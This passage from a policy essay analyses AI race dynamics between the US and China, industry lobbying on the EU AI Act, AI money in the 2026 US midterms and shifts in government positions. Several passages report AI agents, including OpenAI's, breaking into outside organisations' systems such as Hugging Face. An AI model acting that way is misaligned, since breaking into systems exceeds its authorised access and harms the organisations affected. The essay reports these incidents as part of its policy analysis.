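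Believing in the risk is therefore not enough to make a state hold back, even when the risk is enormous. Suppose the risk is 50% if one state races and 55% if both do. A state that is certain its rival will race can expect −60 if it holds back and −55 if it races. It can't remove the 50% risk its rival has already created, so it compares the extra 5 percentage points with the 10 it would lose by falling behind. With these payoffs, holding back against a determined racer makes sense only if a second racer would add more than 10 percentage points of risk. A greater danger does reduce the trust needed for restraint. At 50% and 55%, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will.

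In the game, racing makes a catastrophe more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give two reasons to think it does in reality too. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Safety tests are also much less useful if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. The game leaves out the risk of war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state might attack to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive lead, and that a race might turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

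### Why a state that means to race plays the risk down

A government that has decided to race must defend that decision to its voters, its allies and countries outside the race. Those bystander countries share the danger and gain nothing. If a catastrophe would also mean a loss of 100 for a bystander, its expected loss is 5 when one state races and 8 when two do. The more danger the racing government admits, the stronger the bystanders' case for stopping it.

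Admitting the danger also weakens the domestic case for racing. With these payoffs, racing alone benefits a country only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. A government that publicly accepted an estimate of 15% would be admitting that racing harmed its own people, unless its rival was going to race anyway. A government can therefore defend racing in two ways, by arguing that the danger is small or that the rival won't stop.

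American officials have argued both that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not imminent and that regulation would help competitors. Sriram Krishnan made the first argument. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has used the second to oppose regulation, and in September 2026 Trump said of the stakes, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

A racing state also has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because it wants its rival to hold back. In the first column of the table, it gets 5 if the rival holds back and −8 if the rival races. But a warning from a state that is visibly racing is unlikely to persuade anyone. In both columns, the rival's best reply to a racing state is to race. The warning would also give critics at home something to quote.

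Officials who dismiss the risk may still be sincere. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One group expects whoever builds it first to dominate everyone else, a second expects humanity to lose control of it, and a third expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the world order. The first two groups disagree mainly about whether the builders could keep control. Someone in the first group can therefore believe both that the rewards are huge and that the risk is small. A government that wants to race may prefer advisers who sincerely hold this view.

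Rivalry does not always stop a government from acknowledging catastrophic risk. The Biden administration treated AI as a contest with China and restricted China's access to advanced chips, but it also agreed to a declaration at Bletchley that mentioned catastrophic harm. It did so even though the United States was ahead and so might have had something to lose by admitting the risk.

### How a race narrative changes the choice

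A race narrative describes AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win. According to Transformer, American fears of losing such a contest began in 2017, after China published its national AI plan. Within the game, the narrative can change a government's choice even if nothing else changes.

Rivalry can make officials favour racing by raising the perceived gain. Suppose they come to believe that the winner will gain 30 and the loser will lose 30. At risks of 15% and 20%, racing alone is now worth 15, and being left behind means a loss of 45. Racing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does, although nobody has changed their estimate of the danger. Rivalry can also do this by lowering trust. With the original payoffs and the same risks, an official who thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival will hold back should favour restraint. If a speech or an intelligence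 briefing lowers that estimate to 30%, the same official should favour racing.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the narrative of an AI race from an actual race and argued that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They thought the narrative had some basis, because research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced ambitious goals. They wanted researchers to help find other ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation.

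In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He found no support for it in Chinese leaders' public statements or in the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources. But he thought it plausible that AI would at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori and colleagues). He disagrees with advocates of racing mostly about China's intentions.

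Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge both inputs with their own game. They start with the payoffs as advocates of racing see them, which form another prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. They then lower the value of both racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance. A rival could steal or copy the leading models or sabotage the data centres, and a small lead might not be enough to overcome the rival's defences.

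The paper says that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never leaves it worse off, so a state with any doubt about its rival's restraint would choose to race. For restraint to be stable, racing alone has to be worse than mutual restraint, as it is in the second column of the earlier table. The paper mentions that human extinction could be far worse than a rival's dominance, which might make racing alone the worse outcome, but it leaves this out of its numbers.

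Their better argument is that when a country starts racing, it gives its rival a reason to believe that racing is necessary, so the belief that a race is inevitable can cause one. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they think no real state fits that description.

Whether China is racing depends partly on how racing is defined. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a state as racing only if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI first. In mid-2025 they saw little sign of this from any government. State investment in the most advanced systems was small, researchers moved freely between countries and laboratories, and many leading models were free to download. Rendall and colleagues still found in October 2026 that China did not appear to be racing. The two papers share two authors, so the second is not an independent check on the first.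 The second paper adds that the Trump administration had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which an American government determined to win would be unlikely to do.

Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, disagrees. He describes two "barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Two powers that compete hard for the technological lead are in a race by most people's standards, even if neither is organising its policy around superintelligence. Only the narrower claim that China is making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first would justify abandoning restraint in the game, and there is little public evidence for it. A secret programme would also leave little public evidence, so the claim is hard to disprove.

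Governments have misjudged their rivals before. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), leading scientists of two earlier generations rushed to beat rivals who were not really racing, and later regretted it. The best-known case is the American atomic bomb, many of whose builders thought they were racing a German programme that never came close to producing one. Such mistakes could be more likely with AI, according to the same article, because it is harder to verify what software can do than to count missiles.

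### The case that falling behind is the greater danger

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the most influential case for racing. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons, and that a lead of only months could be enough to secure it. He warned that if an authoritarian state won, it might make its rule permanent. On this view, being left behind would be almost as bad as the catastrophe itself.

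If being left behind is 90 percent as bad as catastrophe, a state whose rival is determined to race should race too, unless doing so would raise the risk of catastrophe by more than 90 percentage points. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in a 2025 paper on superintelligence that Rendall and colleagues quote, think officials could reason this way. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that a government might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI to avoid losing to a rival.

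Aschenbrenner is an exception to the pattern of racers playing down the risk. He did not deny that AI could escape control, but saw this as another reason to stay ahead. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, while a country with a rival close behind could not. Once its victory was clear, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. A separate argument is that safety research depends on AI progress, because researchers need powerful systems to study and could use them as assistants.

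Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, gives a different argument for developing AGI quickly in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that most of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states are likely to miscalculate, so getting through it faster could make the world more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

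The argument for using a lead in AI to work on safety is the hardest to dismiss, because its proponents accept the danger and still recommend speed. But it depends on a government choosing to slow down just when it is about to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it wants dominance and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intended. They also object that Aschenbrenner assumed China would neither attack first nor refuse the deal. The lead also has to be large. Legal scholars argued in Lawfare that competition in AI has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly. If so, no country may ever have a large enough lead.

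Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that the prize could be decisive but recommend deterrence over racing. Each power would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first by covert means or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres. In the game, this lowers the value of being the only one to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence would make matters better or worse. It would allow more time for safety research, but a mistaken strike could start a war between nuclear powers, and better algorithms would eventually let developers do without large data centres that a rival could find.

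### China's official position

China's official documents treat loss of control as a real danger, give the United Nations the leading role in dealing with it, and do not propose that anyone slow down.

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and he called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep it safe, reliable and controllable. China's cybersecurity standards committee followed in September 2025 with the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle, and requires that AI always stay under human control. The framework is more explicit about catastrophe than Trump's January 2025 order or Lutnick's statement on the American institute.

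China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 makes the UN the main channel for governing AI and supports the scientific panel and the dialogue on AI governance that the United States later criticised at the General Assembly. When Premier Li Qiang presented the plan in Shanghai, he also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, headquartered there. China's conduct in 2026 was consistent with the plan. It almost certainly voted for the UN panel in February, and it did not join the military text in A Coruña, which was not a UN document. It did, though, agree to a separate AI dialogue with Washington in September.

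The same documents promote faster development. The action plan encourages experimentation and lower barriers to technology, and the Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for the use of AI throughout the economy. At Davos in January 2025, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang presented safety measures as a way to keep development going, saying that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work.

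In the game, a government that believed in the danger but did not trust its rival might talk about the risk and propose common rules while continuing to develop AI. A government that cared little about the danger but found the subject diplomatically useful might do the same.

### Whether China favours restraint because it is behind

China's best models trail the leading American ones, and American export controls limit its access to advanced chips. Observers might naturally suspect that China supports international rules because they would hold back the United States.

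A state that is behind in a race has an incentive to call for restraint whatever it believes about the risk. Suppose that it would gain only 2 by racing alone, and that if both states raced, the leader would gain 4 at its expense. At risks of 5% and 8%, a shared race is worth −12 to the state behind and −4 to the leader. An agreement that stopped both would therefore be worth three times as much to the state behind as to the leader, even if they had identical views of the danger. A weaker state's call for restraint and a stronger state's refusal are thus both poor evidence of how worried each state is.

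China's conduct does not fit the suspicion that it uses fear of catastrophe to slow the United States. A government with that aim would call for limits on the most powerful models and sign every text that described the danger. China's documents contain no such call, and of the four texts since 2023 that describe a danger of catastrophic scale, China signed only the Bletchley declaration.

A state that is behind might not want a halt, because a halt would preserve the leader's advantage. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. China asks instead for wider access to technology, fewer barriers and a larger role for the UN, where the United States can be outvoted in the General Assembly. These would help a country that was behind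 even if AI were perfectly safe. The suspicion therefore explains China's views on who should govern AI better than it explains what China says about loss of control.

China's warnings could be true, and an agreement with China worthwhile, even if its motive were self-interested. A state that wants restraint because it is behind has a strong reason to keep to an agreement while it remains behind. If it catches up, it may no longer have that reason, but verification would guard against a breach whatever its original motive.

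*What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) asks why warnings about human survival have not brought countries together. The commentary, by Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, first appeared in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. It argues that "AI risk is constructed". Nobody can yet prove which danger is the greatest, so each party promotes a definition that suits it. In Dong's account, Americans emphasise existential risk from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley's companies indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics and trustworthiness, which builds on their experience of regulating data. China describes AI safety as a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies emphasise the problems that their own research is best placed to solve.

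Unusually, Dong applies this reading to China as well, and adds that a constructed risk can still be real and still calls for technical research and safeguards. But the commentary's account of the American position was out of date by September 2025. American scientists and some companies still talked about existential risk, while the US government had largely stopped. If talking about the risk served American interests as much as Dong suggests, the Trump administration would presumably have kept doing it.

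A more general difficulty is that nearly any statement about AI risk will suit somebody, so finding an interest behind it is little evidence of whether it is true. The interpretation is most useful when a government's interests change, because one can then see whether its statements change too. Dong's own conclusion also departs from the official Chinese position. It recommends several competing models of governance, each drawing on lessons from the others, instead of one worldwide framework. This is hard to reconcile with making the UN the main channel.

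### Where rivals could work together on safety research

In the higher-risk version of the game, states need trust. They can build some of it through joint technical work, but such work can also help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors, weighs four risks of this cooperation for four kinds of research. Joint research could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software.

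| Area | Example | Main difficulty | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may see sensitive equipment, and a hidden flaw could let a state fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may bend standards to suit their own industries | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | The rival could use it to build more capable or harmful systems | Harder, but not ruled out |
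| Evaluations | Joint tests of what a model can do | Test methods can reveal secrets or show how to get more out of a model | Harder, but not ruled out |

Verification does best because it is meant to confirm a claim a state has already made, so it need not reveal much that is new. The paper compares it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory using only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. It suggests developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make weaknesses harder to hide. Protocols do well because they mostly record what both sides already know.

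Evaluations are harder to share because the techniques that draw out a model's best performance in a test can also improve the model. Asking a model to "think step by step", for example, raised its scores, and developers have since built this technique into some products. Testing whether a model could attack power grids or other digital infrastructure might also require details of how that infrastructure works. The tests that bear most directly on catastrophic risk are therefore among the hardest to share. Two rivals could more easily test together for false or biased answers, but this would do little to reassure either of them about catastrophic risk.

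Leaders have sometimes helped a rival with safety because it served their own interests. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do so because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. In AI, researchers have cooperated much more than governments. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of these papers had no foreign co-author. The American and Chinese governments did not hold a dedicated dialogue on AI until May 2024, in Geneva.

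The study compares the risks of cooperation but does not estimate its benefits, so cooperation in an area that it rates as less challenging might still achieve little. In the game, the benefit of verification depends on the size of the risk. At risks of 15% and 20%, verification could be enough by itself, because each state would hold back if it were sure that the other was doing so. At 5% and 8% it would not be enough, because a state would still gain 5 by racing even if it were certain that its rival was holding back. Verification would then have to come with a penalty of more than 5 for racing alone, such as economic sanctions.

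## How industrial interests enter national positions

A game-theoretic model of two states treats each as a single player with one set of gains and losses. But within each country, some people gain from an AI rule and others lose, and the rule usually protects far more people than it burdens.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why lobbying tends to favour the few who would bear a rule's costs over the many who would benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule would cost each of five developers $200 million a year and spare each of 300 million people $10 a year in expected harm. The country would gain $3 billion a year and lose $1 billion. If a $20 million campaign could lower the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, it would be worth $40 million to each developer, so any one of them would gain by funding it alone.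 An equally effective campaign for the rule would be worth $600 million to the public but only $2 to each person. Each person would also do better by letting others pay, because the rule would protect them whether or not they contributed.

Catastrophic risk makes the imbalance larger. The harm has not happened yet, so there are no victims who could organise, and many of the people a rule would protect live abroad. A government that hears mostly from developers may mistake their value of C in the inequality p × r × V > C for the country's.

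Olson's argument also suggests that firms will not bother to resist measures they don't have to pay for. A vague declaration costs them nothing, and taxpayers fund safety institutes. Industrial resistance should therefore be weak until the last step on the four-step scale of support for cooperation, which is accepting a binding duty.

### Routes into government

Lobbying is the most familiar route. Companies know more about their products than officials do, so officials have good reason to meet them, but these meetings can crowd out everyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 78% of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day. Lobbying can also make a government's position reflect the interests of another country's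 industry. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), large technology companies lobbied the US government to press their case with the EU.

Campaign money matters most in the United States, where super PACs (political committees that are formally separate from candidates) can raise and spend unlimited sums. Promised investment gives companies influence without any donation, because a government that has announced a new data centre does not want to lose it.

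The last route is the movement of people between companies and government. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who called the idea of imminent AGI harmful, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The European Commission's president chose Siemens chairman Jim Hagemann Snabe as special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe holds shares in an American AI company, according to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*. People who move this way may keep beliefs they already held, so a career history shows that a company had access but not that it changed anyone's mind.

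### The fight over foundation models in the EU

The best-documented case is the dispute over foundation models in the EU's AI Act. A foundation model is a large, general model that other companies can build products on. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed binding duties for the developers of these models, and its negotiators then had to agree on a text with the member states.

Two young companies with a lot at stake had access to senior officials. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in April 2023, had 22 employees. About two months after its founding, its representatives met the head of the European Commission's digital department. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022 and, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, was "known to have the ear" of President Macron. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers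 and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Its founder also attended a cabinet retreat.

O's views had changed. As a minister in 2022 he had said, "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. A year later he helped organise an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. His new job is an obvious explanation, but he may also have objected to something new, because ChatGPT had appeared in between and the Parliament had added duties to the text since his time as minister.

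The negotiators had been making progress on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for more powerful models, when France, Germany and Italy rejected it in November. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called this a U-turn and attributed it to pressure from domestic AI companies. The three governments' joint paper, seen by Euractiv (2023), called for "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Companies would follow a code of conduct that bound them once they signed it, with no penalties at first (The Decoder, *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*). They would also publish technical data sheets giving each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies (Agence Europe, *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*).

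In December, after 36 hours of talks, the Parliament and the member states reached a compromise. It imposed transparency duties on all developers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties, such as assessing and reducing large-scale risks, only on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It dropped most of the Parliament's other proposals, including checks on fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory says that only GPT-4, an American model, was above the threshold at the time. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

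Corporate Europe Observatory overstates industry's influence on catastrophic risk policy when it calls the result a capture of the policy process. The three governments wanted no binding duties on foundation models, and they failed to prevent them. The duties that survived cover large-scale risks, and they are why the EU comes closest to the fourth step of cooperation. The two companies did better than their governments because the heavier duties initially fell on other companies.

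It is less certain how far the companies caused their governments' resistance, though there is some direct evidence. Aleph Alpha argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications of AI and not the models themselves, and the German government adopted that argument. Stanislas Polu, founder of the French start-up Dust, wrote after a dinner at the Élysée Palace that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" announce it the next. Macron publicly supported exemptions, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes his support as "overt lobbying" for open-source providers such as Mistral.

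On the other hand, governments that already wanted a national champion would have met with these companies anyway. In April 2023, before the Parliament had settled its position, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible in AI because of the press coverage. Mistral denied lobbying to block the rules, according to *France's Mistral dials up call for EU AI Act to fix rules*. Lobbying by national companies also does not easily explain Italy's position, since Corporate Europe Observatory names a French company and a German one but no Italian one. The companies probably strengthened a preference that ministers already had and gave them arguments for it.

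Both explanations are political. France and Germany changed their position within months, with the same leaders in office, so a change in moral tradition can't plausibly explain the shift. A European preference for precaution, if there is one, would have led them to side with the Parliament instead.

The companies' interests were less national than they seemed. While Mistral was arguing for a European industry that could compete with American companies, it was also negotiating a partnership with Microsoft, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The two companies announced the partnership in February 2024, with a Microsoft investment of €15 million. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

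Lobbying continued after the Act passed, this time over the code of practice developers can follow to comply with it. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports a complaint that American companies in particular were trying to weaken the code. Mistral and OpenAI signed the code after the Commission published it in July 2025, but Meta refused.

### Investment pledges and the Omnibus

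Just before the Paris summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. Most of the money was to come from private or foreign investors, and much of it was for data centres. The United Arab Emirates alone promised €30–50 billion. These were plans spread over several years, so the total reflects what France hoped for more than what it had received.

The investment pledges gave France a reason to avoid alarming subjects at the summit, since a host courting investors would prefer not to dwell on how AI could cause a disaster. But they are poor evidence that investors dictated the agenda, because France had decided to widen the summit beyond safety long before it announced the total. A wish to build an AI industry could have produced both the agenda and the pledges. The pledges also don't explain who signed the Paris statement. France signed it, but the United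 States, which had announced a much larger private project called Stargate three weeks earlier, did not.

The EU then delayed part of the AI Act through an amending law known as the Omnibus. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. From December 2026, it also bans AI practices that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate imagery of people without their consent.

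In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year delay to the rules, including those for general-purpose models. The Commission had a practical reason to grant part of this request, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The Omnibus left the duties about large-scale risks in place. It therefore shows a retreat from regulating AI in ordinary products and services, where thousands of European firms would bear the cost, but is weak evidence about Europe's view of catastrophic risk.

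### AI money in the 2026 US midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs with ties to rival AI companies spent heavily on the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Leading the Future wants light national rules in place of state laws. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First wants stricter rules and has ties to Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

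| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Olson's argument gives little reason to expect the side that speaks for the wider public to spend more, but that side's money came from a few rich donors and one large company that cared enough to pay, not from the public organising itself. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action, part of the network, had raised. Anthropic barred the use of its money for electioneering, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي*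 (2026), which relays an investigation by The Intercept.

The success rates, 85% for Leading the Future and 59% for Public First, are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, and a group that picked only safe seats could have a high success rate without affecting any result. Its candidates did badly where the outcome was in doubt. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But Democrats did well across the country, so her defeat does not show that the money was useless either.

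It is also unclear how much industry money affected Alex Bores's race. Bores wrote New York's law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future wanted his defeat to warn other politicians. He lost the Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, so even if the money changed the result, it probably had little effect on the AI policy the seat's holder would support.

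Few voters would have known that AI was at issue. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that most of the more than 175 advertisements in a library compiled by critics of the industry do not discuss AI. A candidate who wins with the help of such advertisements has no mandate to deregulate AI and may feel no obligation to. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed the state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

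Its money may have had more effect on politicians it never targeted. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to show others what happens if they regulate without consulting the industry. A legislator who heeds that signal introduces no bill, so the effect would not appear in any election result. The spending could also backfire. By the general election, politicians had reason to fear being associated with AI money, and both networks largely withdrew. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept which found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

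Election results understate the power of those who want to stop a law, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and 41 senators can block them. A treaty needs two thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 can always stop one. If campaign money affects American cooperation with other countries, it will probably do so by making binding duties harder to accept. The president decides whether to sign a declaration, and the timing of donations does not fit the industrial explanation well there. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* reports that the Brockmans gave $25 million to Trump's own super PAC, but they did so months after his administration had refused to sign in Paris.

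### Why hosting a frontier developer did not stop Britain

Hosting a leading frontier AI developer does not necessarily make a government play down catastrophic risk. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, yet it organised the Bletchley summit and built the first government AI safety institute.

This is consistent with Olson's argument, because the institute placed hardly any burden on the company. Taxpayers fund it, and developers choose whether to let it test their models. A test can even help a developer by finding a fault before criminals do. The binding rules that Labour promised in 2024 would have been a heavier burden, but Labour has not introduced them. Industry influence could explain the delay, but so could Labour's wish for growth and for good relations with Washington.

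DeepMind's presence may even have increased official concern. In May 2023 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month he and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also met Rishi Sunak, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". Companies can alert a government to a danger as well as play it down, but officials should still ask which remedies the companies leave out.

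### When companies ask for rules

OpenAI changed its position on regulation within about a year. In August 2025 it warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, against a "patchwork of state rules" (OpenAI, 2025) and lobbied against the state's law on large AI developers, SB 53. By July 2026 its head of global affairs was praising state laws as a route to a national standard. In August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, dated 9 September, Lehane (2026) called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned.

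OpenAI also endorsed four Californian bills that day, on independent assessment of AI risks, standards for AI auditors, protections for children, and screening of orders for synthetic genes. It had lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills, because all four had already passed the legislature. Newsom signed two of them the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. In 2024, Anthropic gave tentative support to an amended version of California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and it endorsed later state bills while OpenAI was still resisting them.

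Established companies can gain from regulation if complying has a large fixed cost. Suppose the monitoring OpenAI wants costs any developer $100 million a year. That is 0.5% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $500 million, the level at which SB 53's main duties begin. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells systems for controlling AI, says such costs could form a "moat" around established companies, though he adds that the protections might be needed anyway. OpenAI says it has already strengthened its own monitoring, so a law requiring it would mostly impose new costs on other companies.

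Vice President Vance had made a similar accusation in Paris, and people close to the White House repeated it in September. But the advantage that regulation gives large firms does not explain why OpenAI changed its position when it did. OpenAI was already an established company in 2025, when it opposed SB 53 and argued that large firms could absorb the costs of state rules while young ones often could not. Any of three later developments explains the change better. By September 2026, its models had become more capable, its agents had attacked another company, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to look responsible.

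The details of a rule determine who gains from it. OpenAI wants national rules to cover only the few laboratories with the most capable systems and to exempt start-ups. This would protect small companies but could still deter a medium-sized one from growing into a direct competitor. OpenAI also has an interest in how much the rules restrict it. Under its June blueprint for national rules, which Lehane's September post recommends, a federal body could evaluate models and suggest safeguards but not block their release, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI's Federal AI Blueprint* (2026). The regulation would be binding, but OpenAI would still decide whether to release a model, which is the decision with the most money at stake.

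Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a group on the other side, and planned to give the same amount again. He withdrew the second gift after OpenAI employees protested, NDTV Profit reported.

In September 2026, the White House chose a voluntary accord with the industry even though OpenAI and Anthropic favored a binding law, so it was not simply doing what the country's largest developers wanted. It may have been serving other companies and investors who preferred no law, but with developers on both sides of the argument, almost any policy will match some company's interests. A fair test of the industrial explanation would require naming in advance which companies a government listens to and what they want. The French and German case comes close to meeting that standard, because Mistral and Aleph Alpha were making their demands before their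 governments rejected the tiered approach.

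## Changes of position under the same government in 2026

Donald Trump was president throughout 2026, and Americans' moral traditions did not change that year. Yet his administration, which voted against the UN's AI panel in February, agreed with China in September to hold talks on the dangers of AI and to open an incident channel, through which the two governments would warn each other of dangerous AI events. Neither culture nor a change of government can explain this shift by itself. The dates only partly support the obvious alternative explanation, a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks online by themselves) broke into outside organisations' computers.

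| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Trump visits Beijing and agrees with Xi Jinping that their governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into the AI platform Hugging Face |
| 20 September | American and Chinese trade negotiators discuss AI in New York |
| 25 September | The White House announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel |
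| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump |
| 3 November | Republicans suffer losses in the midterm elections |
| 10 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the agenda for the next talks |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department tightens restrictions on China's access to chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### The dialogue came before the incidents

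A few days after Trump left Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent listed talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. The newsletter aisafetychina noted that the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024. The Trump administration was therefore returning to formal talks of the kind the Biden administration had held.

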